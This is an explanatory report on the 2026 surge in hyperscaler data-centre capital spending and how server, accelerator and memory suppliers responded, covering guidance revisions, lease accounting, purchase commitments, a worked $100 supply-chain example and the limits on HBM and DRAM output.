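# How chip and memory suppliers responded to the 2026 surge in data-centre spending

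## The spending plans of January 2026 and the chips they buy

In late January and early February 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft announced plans to spend a combined total of about $650 billion that year. Most of that money was for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI) and other online services. Companies that operate data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers. The term usually covers these four, though some analysts add Oracle or Apple.

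This spending is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on assets that last several years, such as buildings, servers and factory machines. A company's public forecast of its spending or results is called guidance. Guidance is not binding, and the hyperscalers revise theirs when they report results each quarter.

A large part of the money goes to the makers of servers, processors and memory chips. In the same weeks, these suppliers had to decide how much to expand their factories to serve customers whose budgets had grown by more than half in a year.

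### Three forecasts and an estimate

Meta and Microsoft reported first, both on 28 January. Meta (2026) expected to spend $115–135 billion in 2026, after $72.22 billion in 2025. Microsoft (2026) gave no figure for the year. It had spent $37.5 billion in the quarter that ended in December and expected to spend less in the next quarter. Any January total therefore has to include an estimate for Microsoft. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, uses $140 billion or more for the calendar year. That looks reasonable, since four quarters at the December rate would come to $150 billion.

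On 4 February, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, forecast spending of $175–185 billion on the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), about double the $91.4 billion of the year before. A day later Amazon (2026) forecast about $200 billion, the largest figure of the four, up from its estimate of $125 billion for 2025.

Amazon's spending forecast is the least specific to data centres because it covers the whole company. Amazon listed robots and low-orbit satellites alongside AI and chips, and GeekWire (2026) noted that the forecast also includes retail warehouses. Still, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the money would go "predominantly" to AWS, its cloud-computing arm, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* (2026).

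Analysts had expected spending to grow much less. Two days before the first reports, *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) put the consensus for 2026 at almost $500 billion for five companies, including Apple. The other four alone planned to spend roughly $150 billion more than that.

### How the guidance moved by October

| Company | January–February | April | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
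| Amazon | about $200bn | about $200bn (inferred) | about $220bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $180–190bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $125–145bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | no guidance; estimate of $140bn or more | about $190bn | about $175bn | about $170bn |
| Total | about $640–650bn | $695–725bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The biggest change in April came on the 29th, when Microsoft gave its first spending figure for calendar 2026, roughly $190 billion. The average analyst estimate had been $152 billion. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its figure to higher component prices. Meta (2026) also gave higher component prices as the main reason for adding $10 billion to both ends of its range. Alphabet added $5 billion to its range, which S&P Global (2026) called the most notable change in the company's quarter. In June, Alphabet (2026)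 repeated the new range to investors and compared it with the roughly $31 billion it had spent in 2022.

Amazon's April entry of $200 billion is an inference. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026) took its total from the *Financial Times*, and the top ends of the companies' ranges add up to $725 billion if Amazon's figure stays at $200 billion. That total is 77% higher than the $410 billion the same count gives for 2025. The lower ends of the ranges add up to $695 billion.

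By July Amazon had raised its planned spending to about $220 billion and Alphabet to $195–205 billion. Microsoft's figure fell from $190 billion to $175 billion because of an accounting change. On 29 July the company announced that it would assume a working life of 25 years for its data centres and offices, up from 15. This affects how it classifies the buildings it rents. American accounting rules treat a long lease much like a purchase, as a "finance lease", if (among other tests) it covers the major part of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so it can become an "operating lease", which is ordinary rent. Microsoft counts finance leases as capex but not operating leases. It said its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged.

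The July total therefore understates the rise since April. On Microsoft's old basis, the total would have been about $735–760 billion. The $15 billion difference hardly matters to chip suppliers, because Microsoft's finance leases are mainly for large data-centre sites, and leaving that amount out cancelled no orders for processors or memory.

The October revision was real but small. Microsoft cut another $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Fitzgerald and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) both give a total of $720–740 billion for the four companies. That is about $85 billion above the January plans, or roughly $100 billion above them without Microsoft's change of method.

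None of the companies has given a figure for its 2027 capex. Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly" and Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of a trillion dollars is likely.

### What they have actually spent

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, by Fitzgerald's count, up 22% from the second quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, including $51.1 billion (about 65%) on AWS. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion.

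In July, Microsoft had expected to spend over $50 billion in the quarter. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed part of the gap between that guidance and actual spending to the late third-party capacity. Hood indicated that weak demand was not the cause, saying, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Pichai had similarly said in February that he expected Alphabet to stay short of computing capacity all year.

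The four companies spent more than $515 billion from January to September. To reach even the bottom of the October guidance, they would have to spend roughly another $205 billion in the last quarter, about the same as in the third. That looks attainable for the group, but the figures for individual companies look odder. Alphabet would need to spend $63–73 billion and Meta $49–59 billion, both far above their records. Microsoft had spent about $117 billion after nine months and would need to spend about $53 billion more, which fits its forecast of over $50 billion for the quarter.

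That leaves Amazon with about $180 billion already spent and only $40 billion to go, half of what it spent in the third quarter alone. Such a sudden drop seems unlikely. The mismatch is probably partly because Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, whereas Fitzgerald also counts finance leases. Amazon may also exceed its guidance. Either way, dividing the year's spending so far by the year's guidance gives a falsely precise estimate of how much is left.

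### Why published totals differ

Within days of the same four reports, newspapers and analysts published spending totals for 2026 that ranged from "over $600 billion" to about $650 billion. The totals mostly covered the same plans.

Some of the spread comes from Microsoft's fiscal year, which runs from July to June. Its fiscal 2026 began in July 2025 and left out the second half of calendar 2026, when its spending was due to be highest. Buchbinder (2026), in *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*, used an estimate of about $105 billion for that fiscal year, at least $35 billion less than Fitzgerald's estimate for the calendar year. This is why Buchbinder gave the total only as more than $600 billion, even with a fifth company, Oracle, included.

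The total also depends on which part of each company's forecast range is used. With Microsoft at $140 billion, the January forecasts add up to $630 billion at the low ends and $660 billion at the high ends. The midpoints add up to $645 billion, close to the commonly used figures. The April headline of $725 billion used the high ends, so comparing it with the January midpoint overstates the increase by about $15 billion.

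Leases are the least visible reason that capex figures differ. Microsoft's capex in the December quarter was $37.5 billion, but it paid only $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment. Finance leases accounted for $6.7 billion of the difference. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease in the quarter it begins, while Meta counts only the principal it repays during the year, which was about $2.5 billion of its $72.22 billion in 2025. Two companies could therefore rent identical buildings on the same terms and report very different capex for the year.

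Even with the definitions settled, the reported number can change with the availability of supply, the price of components and the timing of payments, as Alphabet warned in February. A delivery that slips from December to January changes the year's total but little else. Differences of $10 billion or $20 billion between published totals are therefore weak evidence of demand for chips. Such differences are far too small to explain the rise from $410 billion in 2025.

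### What the money buys

Roughly two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the December quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. About 60% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure went on servers, and the rest on data centres and networking equipment.

A server is a computer that sits in a rack with many others and works for users elsewhere. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, while Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build many of the hyperscalers' machines to order. Every server has a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs its programs. Intel and AMD are the main sellers of CPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft also design their own (Graviton and Cobalt).

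AI servers also contain accelerators, processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, as AI models require. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games. Nvidia sells the largest share by far, and AMD is its main rival in GPUs. The hyperscalers also design their own accelerators: Google has the tensor processing unit (TPU), Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has the MTIA family. By February 2026 Amazon had taken delivery of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. All four companies still buy from Nvidia.

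Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers design these chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For advanced accelerators, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), although Samsung and Intel also run foundries. The foundry builds the circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts it into separate chips. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one module.

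Memory comes in several kinds:

- DRAM is the fast working memory of servers, PCs and phones, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's supply. China's CXMT is a smaller competitor.
- High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM in another form. The maker stacks several DRAM chips and connects them with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and the stack then goes right beside the accelerator. Successive generations have the names HBM3E, HBM4 and HBM4E.
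- NAND flash keeps its contents without power. It goes into solid-state drives, where data centres store files, training data and saved copies of AI models. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make it too, as do Kioxia of Japan and Sandisk of the United States.

Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they can often calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Each time an AI model produces a new piece of text, the processor has to read a great many stored numbers from memory, and it sits idle while it waits for them. HBM shortens the wait by using a wide connection over a very short distance.

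Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. A hyperscaler that dislikes Nvidia's prices can turn to AMD or run more work on its own chips, but the leading accelerators all use HBM. Competition among accelerators therefore does little to weaken the three suppliers' hold on the HBM market. Amazon's February forecast already listed the supply of memory chips among the risks to its results.

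SK Hynix and Samsung announced their own plans on 28 and 29 January. SK Hynix promised a "considerable increase" in its capital spending, and Samsung raised its spending on memory production. Over the same days, analysts studied Meta's budget to identify the suppliers most likely to gain from it, and named AMD and Dell among them.

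## How data-centre spending reaches the suppliers

The money in a hyperscaler's budget passes through several companies before it reaches a memory factory. Meta might pay a server maker, which pays Nvidia for accelerators. Nvidia pays SK Hynix for HBM, and SK Hynix spends part of what it earns on machines to make more. Each company reports revenue on its own timetable, so a supplier's sales can rise well before or after the capex that pays for them.

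### Buildings and equipment

Spending is divided first between the data centre itself and the equipment inside it. Alphabet gives the clearest figures. In the third quarter of 2026, the vast majority of its $51.4 billion of capex went on technical infrastructure. About 65% of that was spent on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres, according to the earnings call that Fitzgerald quotes. Applying this split to the full $51.4 billion gives about $33 billion for equipment and $18 billion for data centres, though both figures are slightly too high because some of the capex was not for technical infrastructure.

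The 65% includes networking equipment, but the 60% that Alphabet gave earlier in the year, and again in July, as S&P Global reported, left it out, so the higher figure does not show that servers are taking a growing share. If networking makes up at least five percentage points of the total, the servers' share did not grow.

Builders and the makers of electrical and cooling equipment receive most of the data-centre money. Chip suppliers get very little of it, but they depend on the buildings because hyperscalers cannot use servers without somewhere to power them.

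The two kinds of asset also wear out at different speeds. A company spreads the cost of a long-lived asset over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly charge against profit is called depreciation. Alphabet generally depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years and data centres over seven to 40 years. If it spends $100 in the third-quarter proportions and spreads each cost evenly, the $65 of equipment adds about $10.80 a year to its expenses, and the $35 of data centres adds between $0.90 and $5. Suppliers get repeat business because a hyperscaler that only wants to maintain its capacity has to replace its servers while the building is still in use.

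Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use, which can be long after the supplier delivered it. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) cites Alphabet's quarterly filing, which lists $145.3 billion of assets still in construction or assembly at the end of September 2026. That exceeds the $132.0 billion of capex Alphabet reported for the first nine months of the year. Its depreciation over the same period was $22.0 billion. Suppliers have probably already booked revenue on much of the equipment in the unfinished assets, while Alphabet has yet to record any expense for it.

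### Who orders from whom

"White-box" manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which make unbranded servers, took most server revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the market-research firm Dell'Oro Group, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. Dell led the branded makers, followed by Supermicro and Lenovo.

A server maker normally books revenue when it delivers the server, and it books the full price, including the chips it bought from others. The hyperscaler pays later, often after a month or more, under the contract's credit terms. A server delivered in September can therefore count towards the maker's third-quarter revenue and the buyer's fourth-quarter cash capex.

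Some parts never pass through the server maker's accounts. A hyperscaler can buy accelerators, memory or drives itself and hand them to the server maker for assembly, an arrangement called consignment. The server maker then books only its fee and the parts it bought, so its reported revenue can be far lower for the same machine.

The accelerator's designer, Nvidia or AMD, is next in the chain. It sells its chips to the server maker or directly to the hyperscaler, and books revenue when it delivers them. Months earlier, it has to order the processors and advanced packaging from a foundry and the HBM from memory makers. These suppliers book revenue when they deliver to the designer, which holds the purchases as inventory until it sells the finished accelerator.

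When a hyperscaler designs its own accelerator, it takes over part of the designer's role and usually pays a partner such as Broadcom to help turn the design into a chip. Alphabet now also sells TPU systems to other companies. The parts for those systems count as inventory, not capex, so Alphabet's capex understates how much it buys from chip and memory suppliers. Alphabet said the build-up of this inventory helped reduce its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex), which was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter.

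The accelerator's designer usually pays the memory maker for HBM, while the server maker or the hyperscaler itself pays for ordinary DRAM and flash. In both cases, the memory maker books revenue when it delivers and records any deposit as a liability until then.

The last payments go to the makers of chip-making machines, such as ASML of the Netherlands and Applied Materials of the United States. They book revenue when they deliver a machine or, for some machines, only after the customer has tested and accepted it. A server order from Meta requires memory but not necessarily new machines, because memory makers use machines they installed earlier, often years earlier. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron order more machines only if they expect demand to last long enough to pay for them. They bear the risk of that decision themselves, although the hyperscalers' spending gives them the cash and a reason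 to expand.

### Commitments that come before capex

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later, such as servers, factory output or electricity. The buyer discloses the amount in the notes to its accounts but normally records no asset or debt until the supplier delivers. Commitments therefore indicate spending that will reach suppliers in later years.

Alphabet's purchase commitments are the largest. At the end of September 2026 they totalled $924 billion, and the company had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The purchase commitments were $332 billion in March, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI军备竞赛成本被低估* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* analysis. They had reached $811 billion by June, according to Chang's *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (2026). Alphabet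 did not explain in detail why they more than doubled in those three months.

The filings of three hyperscalers, which Sean compared, give these amounts at 30 September:

| Company | Purchase commitments | Nearest payments | Leases not yet begun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $924.4bn | $213.4bn within 12 months | $130.5bn |
| Meta | $454.5bn | $45.9bn in the rest of 2026; $121.4bn in 2027 | $355.7bn |
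| Amazon, property and equipment | $159.6bn | $14.0bn in the rest of 2026; $63.9bn in 2027 | $164.9bn (whole company) |
| Amazon, energy, content and software | $94.8bn | not listed here | included above |

The purchase figures are not comparable because the companies count commitments differently. About $122 billion of Alphabet's total is mostly open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out ordinary orders that it can generally cancel. For long-term contracts in which the price or volume can change, Alphabet counts the maximum it might have to pay, while Meta and Amazon count only the minimum. Alphabet's lead is therefore partly due to its method, but the filings don't show how much. Microsoft gives no total in its quarterly filing, but warns that it may have to sign long-term commitments to obtain scarce supplies.

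These totals are also not forecasts of capex. Alphabet's include electricity contracts that run as late as 2054, generally on take-or-pay terms, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the power. Meta's include hardware for Reality Labs, its consumer-device division, and a large amount of computing capacity that it will rent from other cloud companies. Meta would normally record that rent as an operating expense, while the cloud company that buys the chips records the capex.

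The due dates are more useful to a supplier than the totals. Alphabet has $213.4 billion due within a year, which is more than its capex guidance for 2026. Some of that is for energy, content and inventory, but Alphabet has probably already ordered a large part of the equipment it will install in 2027. Its long-term supply agreements run through 2032, with most of the payments due by 2031.

Meta's commitments for 2027 grew with each filing. In March it had $47.65 billion of contract payments due in 2027, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026). The figure was $81.7 billion by June, as 卜 reported in *纳入6280亿美元表外承诺后，Meta股票“贵了”35%？*, and $121.4 billion by September. Meta also had $45.9 billion due in the last quarter of 2026, which makes the jump in spending implied by its guidance look more believable. Much of the $49–59 billion it would need was already under contract, even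 if some of the contracts were for rented computing.

A purchase commitment can tie up a buyer's cash before delivery. One multi-year purchase agreement required Meta to set aside $5 billion in money-market funds, which it cannot use for other purposes until it has met its obligation to buy.

Leases add a further delay between the buyer's payments and the supplier's revenue. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, with an expected cost of $41 billion. It will start renting the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029, but the builders need their money years before Meta pays rent. Meta's reported commitment can also be much smaller than its exposure. It first agreed to rent the Louisiana site for four years, a commitment of about $12.3 billion, with options to extend to 20 years. It also promised to cover certain losses for the project's bondholders if it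 leaves before the 20 years are up, but it recorded no liability because it thought a payment unlikely.

For chip suppliers, a contract that the buyer cannot cancel is better evidence of demand than the buyer's spending guidance, but it protects only the seller that signed it. If Meta has a firm contract with a server maker, SK Hynix still depends on its own contracts with the server maker or with Nvidia. In a downturn, a supplier might also prefer to renegotiate with one of its biggest customers rather than enforce every term.

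### Tracing $100 through the chain

Suppose a hyperscaler spends $100 on an AI data centre. The table first divides that sum using Alphabet's third-quarter split. Every amount below that first division is a round-number assumption, not a measured cost of any particular server.

| Who pays | Who receives the money | Amount | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscaler | Builders and makers of power and cooling equipment | $35 | Alphabet's split |
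| Hyperscaler | Makers of networking equipment | $10 | Assumption |
| Hyperscaler | Server maker | $55 | Remainder of Alphabet's $65 |
| Server maker | Accelerator designer | $30 | Assumption |
| Server maker | Memory makers, for DRAM and flash | $12 | Assumption |
| Server maker | Makers of CPUs, boards and other parts | $9 | Assumption |
| Accelerator designer | Memory makers, for HBM | $5 | Assumption |
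| Accelerator designer | Foundry, for processors and packaging | $3 | Assumption |
| Memory makers and foundry | Makers of chip-making machines | $4 | Assumption |

The example also assumes that Alphabet's split, which covers all its technical infrastructure, holds for an AI data centre. Equipment may well account for more than 65% of spending at a site full of expensive accelerators.

On these numbers, memory makers receive $17 of the $100, including $5 for HBM. The accelerator designer receives $30 and keeps $22 after paying for memory and manufacturing, which has to cover its engineers and its profit. The foundry receives $3. The server maker handles more money than any other supplier but keeps only $4 after paying for parts.

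The $4 for chip-making machines assumes that the memory makers and the foundry spend 30% of their combined $20 of revenue on capex, and that two thirds of that goes on machines. The other $2 pays for buildings and clean rooms, the dust-free spaces where the machines stand. The step from revenue to machine spending is the least certain in the example, because a memory maker that doubts the boom will last could spend nothing extra on machines, and one that expects years of shortages could spend far more than this year's orders bring in.

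The memory figure is also uncertain, because memory took a rising share of spending as prices climbed in 2026. Memory makers can also gain when a hyperscaler replaces Nvidia's accelerators with its own, provided it spends the savings on more computers. If its own chip costs $15 instead of $30, with the same HBM and foundry work inside, a $100 data centre now costs $85. The original $100 then buys about 18% more of everything, and memory makers receive about $20 instead of $17.

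### Counting the same dollar twice

In the example, the hyperscaler spends $65 on equipment. The suppliers' reported revenues come to much more:

- server maker, $55
- accelerator designer, $30
- memory makers, $17
- networking makers, $10
- makers of CPUs, boards and other parts, $9
- makers of chip-making machines, $4
- foundry, $3

The total is $128, almost twice what the hyperscaler paid, although nobody has misreported anything. The $5 for HBM is counted in the memory maker's revenue, again in the designer's $30 when it sells the finished accelerator, and a third time in the server maker's $55.

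Counting each dollar once means subtracting what each company pays the next one in the chain. The server maker then accounts for $4 and the designer for $22. Adding $17 for memory, $10 for networking, $9 for other parts and $3 for the foundry gives $65. The $4 for machines is not added because the revenue of the memory makers and the foundry already includes it.

How much revenue is double-counted depends on who buys the parts. If the hyperscaler bought the accelerators, DRAM and flash itself and consigned them to the server maker, the server maker's revenue would fall from $55 to $13, and total supplier revenue would fall from $128 to $86. The hyperscaler would still have spent $65 and received the same servers. A change in purchasing arrangements can therefore sharply change a server maker's revenue without any change in demand.

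It is safer to add the revenues of companies at the same stage of the supply chain than those of companies at different stages. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron seldom sell finished memory to one another, so their combined memory revenue is a fair measure of what customers paid them. Adding Nvidia's revenue would count high-bandwidth memory (HBM) twice, because Nvidia buys it from these companies and resells it as part of its own products.

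Totals for future commitments also count some spending twice. The *Wall Street Journal* found about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at nine companies, including both buyers such as Alphabet and Meta and suppliers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. When Meta commits to buying servers and Nvidia commits to buying parts for the accelerators in those servers, the total includes the value of the parts twice.

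IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), which retells a Bloomberg report from the end of October, gives a total of more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle alone, with about $1.3 trillion for leases and $1.9 trillion for other purchases. Counting data-centre owners avoids most of the overlap with chip suppliers, but these companies also rent computing capacity to others. If one of them rents servers from another, the total can include both the rent and the order for the servers. Microsoft's purchase figures date from June, three months before those of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon.

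### Why suppliers respond at different speeds

A server maker with parts in stock can assemble and test a machine in weeks, but an advanced processor or DRAM wafer typically spends about three months in the factory, and packaging and testing add more time. A new chip order usually takes two or three quarters to become a working server, if the factories have room for the order.

A memory maker that needs a new factory has to construct the building, fit out the clean room, install machines and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. This commonly takes two years or more from an empty site. A company that already has an unused clean room can move much faster because it mainly has to wait for machines.

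The difference in speed lets orders run ahead of production. Buyers who expect shortages or higher prices also have a reason to order early, which widens the gap. Baron Fung, senior research director at Dell'Oro, suspected that some buyers had brought spending forward into the first half of 2026 to avoid price increases later in the year. A memory maker can't tell an early order from extra demand until the customer later orders less, and by then the maker may already have started building a factory.

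Hyperscalers that raised their budgets in January 2026 could receive more servers that year only if the chips came from factories that were already running or nearly finished. A memory factory started in response to those budgets would be unlikely to produce much before 2028.

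## Why memory output is slow to grow

Until new factories open, memory makers have to get any extra output from the ones they already run. HBM makes this harder because it needs larger chips than ordinary DRAM and a separate assembly process, and a fault in a single layer can ruin a whole stack. A maker that moves existing production to HBM makes fewer bits in total.

### Making an HBM stack

The chips in an HBM stack are cut from DRAM wafers, but each takes up much more of the wafer than an ordinary memory chip of the same capacity. Memory chips divide their storage into banks that can work at the same time. An HBM4 chip has 256 banks, while a chip of DDR5, the standard DRAM in new servers and PCs, has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), which covers a talk by the Micron engineer Raghu Sreeramaneni. Running so many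 banks at once requires extra wiring and power connections, which leave less space for storing data. The vertical wires that connect the chips in the stack also take up space.

Buyers accept the extra silicon because HBM is much faster than DDR5. *Total Recall*, Naji's research for the investment bank William Blair, gives the speed of an HBM4 stack as more than 2,000 gigabytes a second and that of a DDR5 module as roughly 50–100.

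In HBM, a logic chip called the base die sits under the DRAM and drives the wires to the processor. With HBM4, this chip increasingly comes from a foundry process (Sean, 2026, *HBM Base Die, Explained*). HBM supply therefore depends partly on foundry capacity, which other customers also want. Samsung has its own foundry, where HBM4 base dies took an estimated 50–60% of 4-nanometre capacity in August (Wang, 2026, *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4*). Micron makes its HBM4 base dies itself.

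To assemble a stack, the maker grinds the DRAM wafers thin, tests the chips, cuts them apart and places the good ones on a base die. The industry standard limits the height of an HBM4 stack to about 775 micrometres. In a stack with 12 layers and a base die, that leaves an average of less than 60 micrometres for each chip, which is thinner than many human hairs. Chips this thin bend and crack easily, and thousands of connections have to line up at every layer. The maker then bonds the layers, seals the stack and tests it again before advanced packaging.

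Tests before stacking miss some faults, and stacking causes others. Spare connections and memory cells let the maker repair some of these faults, but it can't take a bonded stack apart to replace one bad layer. If one layer in a 12-layer stack fails beyond repair, the maker also loses 11 good DRAM chips and the base die.

Small improvements in yield, the share of products that work, therefore matter a great deal. If each layer in a 12-layer stack independently has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, the chance that all 12 survive is 0.99 to the 12th power, or about 89%. At 98% per layer, it drops to 78%. For an eight-layer stack, the corresponding chances are 92% and 85%.

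Memory makers keep their yields secret, but what they have disclosed is encouraging. SK Hynix raised its HBM4 yield target in October after beating its original plan, as 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, said in May that its HBM4 yields were also improving faster than expected, according to S&P Global. So faulty stacks were probably not the main limit on supply in 2026. Even with perfect yields, HBM4's larger chips would still limit output.

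### The trade ratio

The trade ratio measures how much ordinary DRAM a maker gives up to produce HBM. At a ratio of three, the maker needs three wafers to produce as many bits of HBM as one wafer of DDR5 would hold.

Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) put the ratio at 3 to 1 and warned that it rises with each generation of HBM. The most specific figure for HBM4 comes from an earlier call, in June 2025, when Micron expected a ratio above three and moving towards four, according to the summary *MU (2025 – Q3)*. Bhatia repeated "more than three" in May 2026. Sreeramaneni gave a figure of roughly three in August, but it came from a comparison with HBM3E, the previous generation.

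The best estimate for HBM4 is therefore between three and four. All these figures come from Micron, but Samsung described the same trend in October, when it told investors that HBM4E and HBM5 would need larger chips and more steps to lay down metal wiring, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

The table shows the monthly output of a hypothetical factory that processes 100,000 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month and moves 20% of them to HBM. One unit of output is the number of bits on one ordinary wafer. The figures leave out any change in the manufacturing process.

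| | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total | Change in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the move | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | – |
| 20,000 wafers to HBM, ratio of 3 | 80,000 | 6,667 | 86,667 | −13.3% |
| 20,000 wafers to HBM, ratio of 4 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 | −15.0% |
| 26,667 wafers to HBM, ratio of 4 | 73,333 | 6,667 | 80,000 | −20.0% |

The factory's total output falls by 13–15%, although it processes as many wafers as before. The supply of ordinary DRAM falls by more, a fifth. If the ratio rises from three to four, as in the last row, the factory has to move another 6,667 wafers a month to HBM to produce the same number of HBM bits.

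To get back to its original total at a ratio of three, the factory would need either another 13,333 wafers of ordinary DRAM a month or about 15% more bits from every wafer it already makes.

### Finer processes, new machines and new buildings

Memory makers can usually add output most quickly by getting more bits from each wafer, because this needs no new building. They do this by switching to a finer manufacturing process, which fits more memory cells into the same area. Micron's newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, stores 30% more bits in a given area than the one before it, according to the *MU Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

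Switching to a new manufacturing process still takes more than a year. Micron shipped the first qualification samples of one 1-gamma product in the spring of 2025, and expected the 1-gamma process to produce most of its DRAM bits only in the second half of 2026. Its next process is due to enter volume production in the second half of 2027.

Finer processes also add fewer bits than they once did. A DRAM cell stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, which must hold enough for the chip to read the bit reliably. As cells shrink, the capacitor must be taller and narrower to hold that charge, which makes it harder to manufacture. Finer patterns need more steps and more machines. If the clean room is already full, the extra machines take space from others, and the factory can process fewer wafers.

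Micron's NAND flash capacity was down about 10% at the end of its 2025 fiscal year to make room for a newer process, according to the same summary of its June 2025 call. If a DRAM factory also lost 10% of its wafers during such a change, 30% more bits on each remaining wafer would raise its output by only 17%. The factory in the example above would need nearly all of that gain to offset its move to HBM.

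A new cell design could help. Engineers measure a cell's area in multiples of F², the square of the smallest feature they can print. Today's cells take up about 6F², so a 4F² cell would be a third smaller with features of the same size. SK Hynix is developing both 4F² cells and three-dimensional DRAM, but for now it plans to get as much as it can from the 6F² design.

Adding machines to a clean room with spare space avoids the loss of wafers and takes from several months to over a year. Micron recently bought a site in Taiwan with 300,000 square feet of existing space. In the *Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) in June, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said he expected meaningful shipments from the site in mid-2027, about a year after the call.

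Few such spaces are left. SK Hynix expects its newest factory, M15X, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). Some makers have also converted clean rooms from NAND to DRAM, Mehrotra said, which only moves the shortage to NAND.

New factories add the most output but take the longest to start producing. Micron began building its second Idaho factory in 2026 and expects the first wafers in late 2028. In January 2026 it also broke ground on a factory in New York that should supply memory from 2030. A factory reaches full volume well after producing its first wafers, so the full increase in output will come later than these dates.

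Companies can shorten some of this work by paying, for example, for extra shifts or earlier machine deliveries. Mehrotra also listed permits, energy supplies and a shortage of skilled construction workers as obstacles, and a single company has less control over these. Micron had already warned in December 2025 that clean rooms were taking longer to build in many parts of the world, and every maker now expanding competes for the same builders.

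### Why more factories do not bring equally more memory

On 28 October 2026 SK Hynix used many of these points to answer investors who feared that the industry was building too much. The company said that supply does not rise in proportion to investment or the number of new factories (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정"*). HBM and other advanced products use more of a factory's resources, and moving to finer processes adds less output than it used to. Some of the investment therefore pays for the change to newer products and processes, with little or no increase in bits.

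If the example factory had added a building for another 20,000 wafers a month and used them all for HBM, it would have produced 20% more wafers but only 5–7% more bits. Spending can also come years before output. *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Micron expected to spend most of the increase in its capex in the second half of fiscal 2027 on buildings.

SK Hynix has an interest in this argument, since fear of a glut could hurt its share price and weaken its position with customers. The argument also shows only that supply grows more slowly than investment. Output is still rising quickly by the standards of most industries, and its growth is slow only compared with that of demand. SK Hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM bits in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, and Micron forecast industry-wide growth in the low to mid-20s percent for 2026.

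Part of the delay is also a choice. SK Hynix is speeding up construction of the shells of its new factories, but it plans to open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Before it commits, it looks at its customers' finances and access to funding as well as their spending forecasts. This is sensible, because it could otherwise end up with expensive idle machines. It also makes today's slow growth a less reliable guide to output a few years from now. Once the shells are ready, SK Hynix will have finished much of the slowest work and could expand faster if it wanted to.

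### From 12 layers to eight

Nvidia and some other buyers have considered putting less memory on each accelerator as a quicker way to stretch the supply. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, an accelerator due in the second half of 2027. From the third quarter of 2026 it was also considering eight-layer HBM4E and eight- or 12-layer HBM4, according to the market-research firm TrendForce's *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E* (2026). Some cloud companies were considering similar cuts for their own chips.

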